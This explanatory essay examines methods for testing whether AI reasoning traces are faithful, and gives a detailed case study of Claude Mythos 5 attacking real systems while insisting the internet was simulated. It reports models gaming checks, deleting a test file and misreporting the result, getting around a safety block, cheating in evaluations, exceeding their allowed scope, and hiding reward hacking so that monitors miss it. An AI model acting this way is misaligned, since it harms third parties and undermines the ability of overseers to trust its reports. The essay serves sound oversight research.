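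How strongly agreement supports a report also depends on what the report says. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses how an unlikely story from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a likelier one, because they would rarely invent the same odd details. Two sources could easily agree by chance that a model leaned towards "yes", but they are unlikely to agree by chance that it used 0.8 as an intermediate result.

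### Tracing the computation

The evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 came from a method called circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.
2. They ran a prompt through the substitute and calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the output.
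3. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand, which left a diagram of the main steps.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

In a simple case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step was real. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If the model's written reasoning had included only the two-step route, circuit tracing would have confirmed that route but also shown that the reasoning was incomplete.

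When the model added 36 and 59, one important feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The volume number and the journal's starting date implied a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The references contained no written sum, so this is further evidence that the feature does arithmetic and doesn't just respond to the look of an addition problem.

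They tested the backward reasoning about the cosine in a similar way. Suppressing the features for the user's 4, or for division by 5, made the model less likely to write 0.8. This contradicts the trace, which implies that the 0.8 came from calculating a cosine.

Circuit tracing is largely independent of the model's stated reasoning. It starts from the activations, so a model's habit of repeating schoolbook explanations cannot directly affect the result. The researchers must still interpret the features, and in these cases they already had a clear idea of what they would find. They limited the risk of seeing what they expected by settling on labels for the features before measuring the effects of suppressing them.

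The method is less consistently credible, even on the roughly one in four prompts where it gives satisfying insight. It studies a substitute that only approximates the model. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model had used the user's hint. When the model claimed to have used a calculator, they found no sign of a real calculation, but they could not rule out that the method had missed one. The method is therefore better at confirming that a computation took place than at showing that none did.

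Researchers can check the method on a model trained to conceal a known influence. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models (the programs that score responses during training) and penalised it for mentioning them. One bias was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing such biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of adding the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The test was not blind, because the researchers knew about the training beforehand, but the method did detect an influence that the model had learned not to disclose.

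Finding the same concept in a trace and in the model's activations does not show that the concept influenced the answer. Suppressing the concept and measuring the effect gives much stronger evidence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions both directly and after a trace, and compared the features active at the answer. They then suppressed the features common to both and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The overlap between the two sets of features was generally high, but it barely predicted the size of the fall. When the overlap was above the median, the fall was above the median in 54% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A concept's absence from the trace does not rule out influence either, because some concepts that influenced the answer never appeared there.

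### Turning activations into sentences

A faster method uses a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls this tool an activation verbalizer. Anthropic trained an earlier version of the same model to summarize the meaning of the activations at a single token.

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps in other software), Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined an unused variable, No_macro_used=True. The model wrote nothing about anyone checking its work, but for the tokens in that line the verbalizer produced phrases such as "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

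Anyone who reads the script can see that the label is false. The motive is less certain, because Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. Still, the false label has no function in the program, so it looks like an attempt to fool an automated check, as Anthropic suggests, and the verbalizer's phrases fit that reading.

Verbalizers can also confabulate, for instance inventing details of the context. Anthropic therefore looks for concepts that appear consistently in the tool's descriptions, especially at several tokens, and treats these as solid evidence that the activations represent the concept. Repetition protects against random errors, but less well against systematic bias, because the same tool describes every token and the activations at neighbouring tokens are related. Ten similar descriptions from one verbalizer are more like the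 copying witnesses in the Smith example than like ten independent witnesses.

A second episode shows how hard it can be to weigh these tools against each other. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic searched the activations with a dictionary of features and found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader.

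Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to include the right feature. That may be so, but the dictionary is the more independent source, since it does not rely on a language model to write plausible descriptions. The activations could also represent grading simply because the prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass.

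In a third episode, the two tools detected different things. A safety check had blocked a dangerous permission setting, and the model planned a way around it. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active, while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks both tools were right, because a model can represent that it is getting around a check without representing this as wrong. An investigator using only the features might have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving, and one using only the verbalizer might have seen nothing to worry about.

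### Logs of actions

Many models now work as agents that run commands, open files and search the web. The software around them can log each action, whatever the model writes about it. Such a log is good evidence against false claims about what the model did. If the model writes in its trace that it used a calculator, but the log contains no call to one, the claim is false.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used records of this kind to study cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope, without assuming any intent to deceive. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the test. An automated monitor reviewed the whole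 sequence of reasoning and actions in each run.

Every model in the 2026 analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes, often without reasoning about it in its traces. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

One attempt came to light differently, through a security alert. A configuration error had made a test impossible to solve, and the model triggered the alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The alert is close to ideal independent evidence because it did not depend on the model's trace or on anyone's interpretation of it.

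The monitor's verdicts are less independent than the raw logs because it read the reasoning along with the actions. Cheating might be easier to detect when the trace mentions it. If so, the monitor would have missed mainly unmentioned cheating, and the true share of cheating that goes unmentioned would be higher than AISI found. An agent that can edit the raw logs could remove evidence, so they are most credible when the model has no access to them.

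A model can leave its cheating unmentioned without giving a false account of its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Without a trace for that step, there is no stated reasoning that could be unfaithful, but a supervisor who relies on traces will still miss the cheating.

A log also can't confirm a model's reason for acting. Suppose a model writes that it deleted a file because the file was out of date. The log can show that the model deleted the file, and the file's history may show that the contents were old, but neither shows that the model deleted it for that reason. To find that out, a researcher would have to rerun the task with an up-to-date file or look at the activations.

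### Asking the model or a second copy

The easiest way to check a trace is to ask the model about it afterwards. AISI asked models whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since even models that admitted an action often described it as allowed.

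Agreement between a trace and a model's later answer is weak evidence that the trace is faithful. If the model answers in the same conversation and the trace is still part of its input, it can agree by repeating the trace, so its answer isn't independent of the trace.

A fresh copy of the model that sees only the original question and answer can't repeat the trace, but it has the same parameters and so the same learned habits. If Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, every copy will tend to describe carrying the 1, even though it doesn't add that way. Agreement among a hundred copies would add no evidence beyond the first copy's account, because they would all be wrong for the same reason.

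Bloch's advice about identical accounts applies to a model's self-reports. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers to varied questions about its own circumstances with "This is a question I", and used the same eight-word phrase about not performing distress or "serene acceptance" in 15% of answers. Such close agreement suggests a learned formula more than repeated observation of the same inner state. Mythos Preview's answers were less uniform, with no five-word sequence appearing in more than 8% of them. Anthropic takes this as a slight reason to trust them more, but still considers the reliability of the model's self-reports highly uncertain. Variety is only weak evidence, since a model could also learn to vary the wording of a false account.

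Using a model from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In psychological research on how people judge testimony, Madsen treats sources with a common background as partly dependent. Language models share this kind of background because developers train them on much of the same human writing, so another company's model might well give the same schoolbook account of 36 + 59. An activation verbalizer built from an earlier version of the model it describes has even more in common with that model.

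Questioning a model is more useful when its answers can be checked. If a model's answer includes the claim that it found the grading criteria in a certain folder, an investigator can search the log for the command that opened the folder. Any support for the claim then comes from the log, and the answer only helps the investigator find it. Claude Mythos 5's answers to questions about its disputed trace need the same kind of check.

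### Signals that a reading model misses

Developers often have another model read a trace and judge it. That judgement derives from the trace, so it is not corroboration, and the reading model can also miss things. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks on which GPT-5.2, reading the trace, falls short. For comparison, they trained probes on the activations of the model that wrote the trace, and a simple classifier that uses only word statistics and gives more weight to words that are frequent in one trace but rare in others.

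One difficult task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. On a problem about ice-cream flavours, Qwen checked its answer 13 times without changing it, and each check might have been the last. Ivanova and colleagues cut traces off just before the model stated an answer and had it continue from that point 50 times. Because a single continuation might end early by chance, they kept a case only if at least 45 of the continuations agreed, either ending the reasoning within 20 to 60 tokens or carrying on for more than 200.

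They also balanced the cases by length, because longer traces are more likely to be near their end and a classifier could otherwise succeed by measuring length alone. The model was about to stop in half of the cases. When the probes were tested on kinds of problem they had not trained on, they all achieved an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in at least 93% of cases in that test.

For most of the tasks, the researchers used a score that penalises this sort of bias:

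score = share of positive cases identified × share of negative cases identified.

Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A reader that always predicts a stop gets every positive case right and every negative case wrong, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Another task involved Gemma 3 27B, which tends to disparage itself when it fails. The researchers gave it a command for deleting itself, then had the user repeatedly tell it that its answers were wrong. The task was to predict from the conversation whether the model would use the command in its next reply. Here too, the probes and word statistics did much better than GPT-5.2.

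Probes or word statistics did better than GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which reading falls short, so this result doesn't show that a reading model would lose two times out of three in practice. The classifiers also learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. The researchers tested only GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort, and do not claim that better prompts or models would also fail. No method was best on every task, and GPT-5.2 was clearly best at predicting the response to a follow-up question.

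The word-statistics classifier used only the text, so where it outperformed GPT-5.2, the trace contained a signal that GPT-5.2 had failed to use. But word counts and careful reading both rely on the trace, so agreement between them adds little independent support. A probe provides more independent evidence because activations can contain information that never appears in the trace. It is not fully independent, though, since the model computes those activations partly from the words it has already written.

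## One disputed trace examined: Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package on a public registry for the fictional company to install. Fifteen real systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's live database. The registry removed the package within an hour. For most of its run of nearly 1,900 actions, the model wrote in its trace that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

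Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, accepted what the model had written. It said the model had believed the registry was part of the simulation, and it judged this and two similar incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a longer analysis. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that the model's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

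Langlois and Seignobos's advice to judge each statement separately is useful here. The model wrote that the internet was simulated, which was false. It also wrote that it believed this, and implied that it went ahead for that reason. The dispute is about whether it held the belief and whether the belief was why it went ahead, and evidence about one question is not always evidence about the other.

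### Answers that changed under questioning

To test the model's consistency, the researchers cut the transcript off at various points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled the model's reply. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, usually a hedge such as 10%, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

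Anthropic concludes that at least one of the conflicting answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That is a little too strong, because the model may have no settled estimate and produce a new one each time someone asks. But the researchers gave the model no new evidence about the internet between the two answers. They only pointed out that its estimate was hard to reconcile with its behaviour, and the model usually changed the estimate rather than the behaviour.

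The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told that operators would not read its reply. It did so in 27% of replies described as private notes, compared with 13% of ordinary replies. An author who tells the public what it considers proper would show the same pattern, but describing a reply as private might also prompt a model to speculate. The question's wording mattered too, since a general "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from a direct question about the real internet.

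Without other evidence, these conflicts would show that the model's stated confidence was unstable, but not which of its answers was closer to the truth. They also come from conversations outside the incident, so nobody could have found them by reading the trace alone.

### Doubts that faded after the decision

The model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. When the researchers paused the transcript shortly afterwards and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. The rate then dropped to near 60%, where it stayed until about action 170, and fell to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

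Most of the model's confidence that the internet was simulated came after it decided to go ahead. If that confidence had been the reason for the decision, it should have come first. The written arguments follow a similar order. At action 81 the model noticed signs that the internet was real. At action 82, when it had already chosen the plan, it wrote that publishing the package on a real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, then reasoned again that the internet was simulated.

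Anthropic's July account gives two of the model's arguments. The model did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged the environment. The model was in effect testing its surroundings for anachronism, and it got a false result, presumably because its idea of the present was out of date.

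The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the model invented its belief to suit the plan. The prompt had said from the start that there was no internet access, so the premise came before the plan, even if the arguments for it came later. The question was also about the model's actions, so the answers may partly reflect what it was doing at each point. But that can't explain the later part of the curve, because acknowledgement was lowest around the most harmful step. Other language models sorted most of the replies, and the researchers did not check them all by hand, so the shape of the curve is more dependable than the exact percentages.

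### The transcript and what had shaped it

Anthropic has released the transcript, lightly redacted, so readers have the model's own words rather than a summary. But the model did not always have the full record, because at about actions 870 and 1,690 the software compacted its context, replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary to stay within the model's length limit. Such a summary can include a conclusion but omit the doubts that came with it.

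The two compactions had opposite effects. After the earlier one, the model's acknowledgement of possible harm fell from between 5% and 25% to almost nothing. After the later one, it jumped to about 40%, then settled near 30%. The model had the same internet connection before and after, so the jump suggests that something in the longer text had been suppressing its doubts. The effects presumably differed because the two summaries kept different things.

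The model's training is also part of the trace's provenance. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded it. The company also suggests that long practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one when unsure. This habit would make an honest mistake more likely.

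Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that it could not complete legitimately, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, the company gave a copy from midway through training more of these impossible tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy had a median score of 2 in simulated tests, while the released model had 4. This history gives reason to expect that the released model would be slow to give up and quick to find reasons for continuing, but it does not show whether the model behaved that way in this run.

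### Separate copies, activations and an outside witness

The model's actions are well corroborated. The transcript records them, and the journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone outside the company had correctly identified the package on the public registry. Neither the record of actions nor the package can confirm what the model believed when it published the package.

The researchers looked for evidence about the belief by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original trace, the model clearly described about 1% as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

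The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could leave unanswered. Still, among the outputs that were classified in the trace, only about 1.5% were labelled real. Agreement between a model and its copies is weak evidence because they share the same habits, but here the copies disagreed with the original, so Mythos 5 was evidently able to recognise the signs.

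A more serious objection is that the copies had not read the prompt. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should discount a realistic detail. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure that the internet was simulated, and each realistic output was twice as likely if the internet was real. One such output should raise the probability that it was real from 1% to only about 2%, but ten independent ones should raise it to about 91%. The prompt can therefore justify dismissing a few signs, but not hundreds, unless they all had the same innocent explanation.

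The model described what it had found as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A good enough replica of the internet could explain any output, so no output counts against the idea. Someone who accepts it still has to ask how likely anyone would be to build such a replica for one exercise. The model never tested the idea systematically.

A fairer experiment would give the copies the prompt but not the model's later reasoning. In the closest test to this, other models read the transcript up to the decision and answered whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, said they were real about 65% of the time, while Mythos 5 said so at most 22% of the time. The context therefore did not force the conclusion, although a model may be more candid about a transcript that another model wrote.

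The evidence from activations is much weaker. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, an activation verbalizer gave some indication that it was real.

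Such tools can confabulate, and "real" in the descriptions may not always have meant "not simulated". One description referred to a real checkout page having loaded, which could just mean that the page worked. The same tool found signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 replies to the researchers' questions. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe what the reply openly does. The company calls these results inconclusive on their own.

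### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

A model might sincerely hold a belief that isn't the reason for its actions. To test whether the belief motivated the model, the researchers changed the evidence and reran the model from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan. They edited the latest output or inserted a new one to point more clearly to a real or a simulated internet, for instance with genuine or fake certificate details. The model then continued for five turns.

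At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% with evidence of reality. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one run it wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". At action 58, it took actions outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of runs, and the evidence had no significant effect on the rate.

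The test is like raising a rejected loan applicant's income to see whether the decision changes. If the model had gone ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more hesitant. The experiment suggests that the stated belief influenced its actions much less than the trace implies. The original trace also hints at this. Five times, the model responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though never when it was considering a harmful action.

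The rise to 88% may overstate how much the model's belief changed, because the figure includes any statement that the target might be real. Before the model committed to the plan, the researchers also asked it whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of runs with evidence of reality, 10% without added evidence and 3% with evidence of a simulation. The error bars for 17% and 10% overlap. The added details may have prompted the model to remark on realism without much changing its overall judgement, in which case it had little reason to act differently.

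A blunter intervention did change them. When the researchers added one line saying that the server was a live host on the public internet and not part of an exercise, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The line should have had no effect if the model was wholly indifferent to whether its target was real or simulated, so its belief mattered to some extent, as the trace implied.

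Both results fit a model that stops only when it is nearly certain that its target is real, say at least 95% sure. Evidence that raised its estimate from 5% to 50% would fill the trace with doubts without changing its actions, while a flat statement that the target is real would make it stop. Such a trace would be misleading about how cautious the model was, because at action 82 the model wrote that a real attack would be unacceptable, which suggests that a substantial chance of one would matter.

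Part of the cause may be momentum, since an explicit reminder had less effect as the model kept working. When the researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and 40% after three.

Experiments on another incident found a wider gap between statements and actions. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for a security test of the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person, whom it called a persona. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran this case in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's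 behaviour* (2026), after editing the summary the model received when its context was compacted.

With about four added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 such pieces, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Those instructions were in a summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic's decisive line was in the latest output, so the difference is roughly what one would expect from the experiment with reminders.

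### Sincere error, motivated reasoning or insincere statement

If the statement was a sincere error, the model weighed the evidence badly but did not favour either answer. If it came from motivated reasoning, the model's judgement leaned towards whichever answer let it continue, whether or not it was aware of this. If the statement was insincere, the model had concluded that the internet was real and wrote the opposite. The table shows roughly how well each reading fits the evidence.

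| Finding | Sincere error | Motivated reasoning | Insincere statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies judged most outputs real | Possible, given the prompt | Expected | Expected |
| Doubts faded after the decision | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| More doubts in "private" replies | Hard to explain | Possible | Expected |
| Stated doubt rose, actions did not change | Possible, if the belief barely moved | Expected | Hard to explain |
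| A plain statement stopped the original action | Expected | Possible | Hard to explain |

Insincerity has the least support. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A model that was hiding what it knew would have had little reason to write openly that its target might be real. If it already knew the target was real, the line that stopped it contained no new information. However, that line may have removed its excuse for continuing, and the difference between its public and private replies is still a reason not to rule insincerity out.

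Sincere error explains the early part of the run, when the prompt was the model's main evidence, much better than the later part, because honest mistakes should sometimes lead to conclusions that hinder the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured his being simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence for either explanation. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability alone is an unlikely cause. However, this evidence comes from the other incident, and the researchers chose which arguments to count as invalid.

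Anthropic's simulated versions of the exercises show a similar pattern. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Its reasons differed, but they all implied that no real person would be hurt. The result is less damning than it looks, because the environment was simulated and the model was therefore partly right.

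Motivated reasoning therefore seems the best explanation, and both organisations take a similar view. Like the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings, it does not require an intention to deceive. On this reading, the trace may be accurate about the conclusion the model was working from but unfaithful about how the model reached it. The trace presents the simulation as an inference from certificates and dates, when the conclusion probably came in large part from the wish to finish the task, or whatever in a model corresponds to a wish.

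### A monitor persuaded by the trace

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incident. One of them, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the trace. When the researchers removed the trace and left the instructions, actions and outputs, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's repeated statements that the environment was simulated had led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted.

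Hiding traces from monitors would not work in every case. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a real company's system, and the same monitor would probably have caught it only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its trace. A supervisor could run the monitor both with and without the trace and investigate when the verdicts differ widely. In the Mythos 5 case, they would have differed enough to give a clear warning.

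### METR's investigation

By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. AISI is also sharing the transcripts of its own incident. Searches in early December 2026 found no published findings from METR on either case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and is based on that document alone.

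For now, all the published experiments on this transcript come from the company that made the model. Outsiders can use the public transcript to check the model's wording and the order of its decisions. They would need the model without its usual security safeguards to repeat the reruns, and access to its internal workings to check the activation evidence.

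## How much weight a test result can carry

The case against the Mythos 5 trace combined several tests, none of which would have settled it alone. To weigh such results, a reader needs to know how often each test is wrong and how common unfaithful traces are. Both figures can go out of date, because models change and developers sometimes train them on what a test measures.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

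The likelihood ratio of a test result compares how often it occurs with unfaithful and with faithful traces:

likelihood ratio = P(result | unfaithful) / P(result | faithful).

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

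odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 labelled traces from Shen and colleagues' FaithCoT-Bench, of which 340 (26%) were unfaithful. Suppose a test flags 70% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 30% of faithful ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Before the test, the odds that a trace is unfaithful are 340 / 963 = 0.35. A flag raises them to 0.82, which is a 45% probability that the trace is unfaithful.

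Counting the traces gives the same result. The test flags 238 of the 340 unfaithful traces and about 289 of the 963 faithful ones, so 45% of the 527 flagged traces are unfaithful. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, which lowers the probability that a trace is unfaithful from 26% to 13%.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the trace is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 26% |
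| One pass | 0.15 | 13% |
| One flag | 0.82 | 45% |
| Two flags, the second test always repeating the first | 0.82 | 45% |
| Two flags, the second test repeating the first half the time | 1.08 | 52% |
| Two independent flags | 1.92 | 66% |
| Five independent flags | 24.4 | 96% |

A trace with one flag is still more likely to be faithful than unfaithful. The invented test works about as well on these traces as treating every wrong answer as unfaithful, so it isn't unusually bad.

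Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent, as with witnesses. Two language models that check the same text for suspicious signs are probably closer to the rows with repetition than to the row with two independent flags. Five independent tests would be enough to reach 96%, but that may be more than anyone has.

A test's AUROC doesn't determine how strong a flag is as evidence. The test above has an AUROC of 0.70, and so does a test that flags only 41% of unfaithful traces but just 1% of faithful ones. A flag from that second test has a likelihood ratio of 41 and raises the probability that a trace is unfaithful from 26% to 94%, while a pass lowers it only to 17%. The second test is therefore much better for accusing a particular trace, though the first is slightly better for someone who wants reassurance from a pass.

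### Choosing a starting rate

The 26% is an average over easy and hard questions, and over right and wrong answers. Among traces with wrong answers, 45% were unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. If the illustrative test were equally accurate in both groups, a flagged trace would have a 66% probability of being unfaithful if its answer was wrong, and 27% if its answer was correct. A reader who starts from 45% because the answer is wrong would count the same evidence twice by also treating the wrong answer as a test result.

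Unfaithful traces can also be far rarer. DeepSeek R1 gave systematically contradictory answers to 0.37% of paired questions. That figure doesn't measure the share of unfaithful traces, but if it did, 100,000 traces would include 370 unfaithful ones. The test would flag 259 of them, along with 29,889 faithful traces, so fewer than 1% of flagged traces would be unfaithful. A second independent flag would raise the probability only to about 2%. The test would need a likelihood ratio of about 270 for one flag to make a trace as likely to be unfaithful as faithful. If it still caught 70% of unfaithful traces, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 385 faithful traces.

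The illustrative test would still help someone who has time to study only some traces closely. In the FaithCoT-Bench example, the flagged traces make up 40% of the total and include 70% of the unfaithful ones. A flag is then a reason to rerun the model or ask for its logs, but it doesn't show that the trace is false.

### Judging one trace and comparing models

A weak test can be much better at comparing models than at judging traces, because random errors average out. If a share *u* of a model's traces is unfaithful, the illustrative test will flag this share of them:

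flag rate = 0.70u + 0.30(1 − u) = 0.30 + 0.40u.

A model with 20% unfaithful traces has a flag rate of 38%, and one with 30% has a flag rate of 42%. With 5,000 traces from each model, chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. A researcher could be fairly confident about which model was worse without knowing which flagged traces were unfaithful.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that differ between models. Suppose the first model's style leads the test to flag 35% of its faithful traces instead of 30%. Its flag rate becomes 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 42%, the same as the worse model's. Testing more traces would then increase confidence in the wrong conclusion that the two models are equally faithful.

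*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a real case of this kind. Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered science questions containing hints, and the researchers kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The researchers checked whether several automatic measures ranked the models in the same order. One measure estimated how much a model needed its trace by comparing its answer probabilities with and without access to the text. On that measure the DeepSeek model scored higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Needing the trace is a different property from acknowledging a hint, so the measure may have been right about which model needed its trace more, but it would have misled anyone who used it to find out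 which model discloses its influences more often.

### Forgers who learn from critics

The calculations so far assume that a test's error rates stay the same. In *Forgers and Critics* (1990), the historian Anthony Grafton argues that forgery and criticism developed together. Forgers had to satisfy the critics of their day, and critics improved their methods by working on forgeries.

Sometimes the same person forged texts and worked on how to detect unreliable ones. In 1498 Annius of Viterbo, a Dominican friar, published a collection of supposedly lost ancient histories that he had written himself. He also provided rules for deciding which ancient historians to trust. By these rules, official records kept by priests were more trustworthy than the works of individual Greek authors, and his invented texts met this standard. Later writers on historical method took the rules seriously. Erasmus,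 an expert at detecting spurious works among the writings of the Church Fathers, probably forged a treatise on martyrdom and printed it as the work of St Cyprian.

Once a clue has exposed one generation of forgers, the next can therefore learn to avoid it. Language models can change in a similar way without any intention. If training favours traces that pass a test, later traces will pass more often, whether or not they have become more faithful.

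Models also learn from text about monitoring, much as a forger might learn from reading critics. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes an experiment in which Haskins and colleagues trained models on documents about monitoring reasoning traces. A model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its trace predicted how much it would obscure its reasoning after this training. This held for some skills, such as starting each sentence in a prescribed way, but not for writing in capital letters.

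### Penalising bad reasoning

The most direct way to spoil a test is to penalise a model during training when its trace reveals bad intentions. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

More recent figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the traces. Features associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 26% more common in the solutions, while related vocabulary became 61% less common in the traces. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the traces were no longer visible to the training process,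 mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

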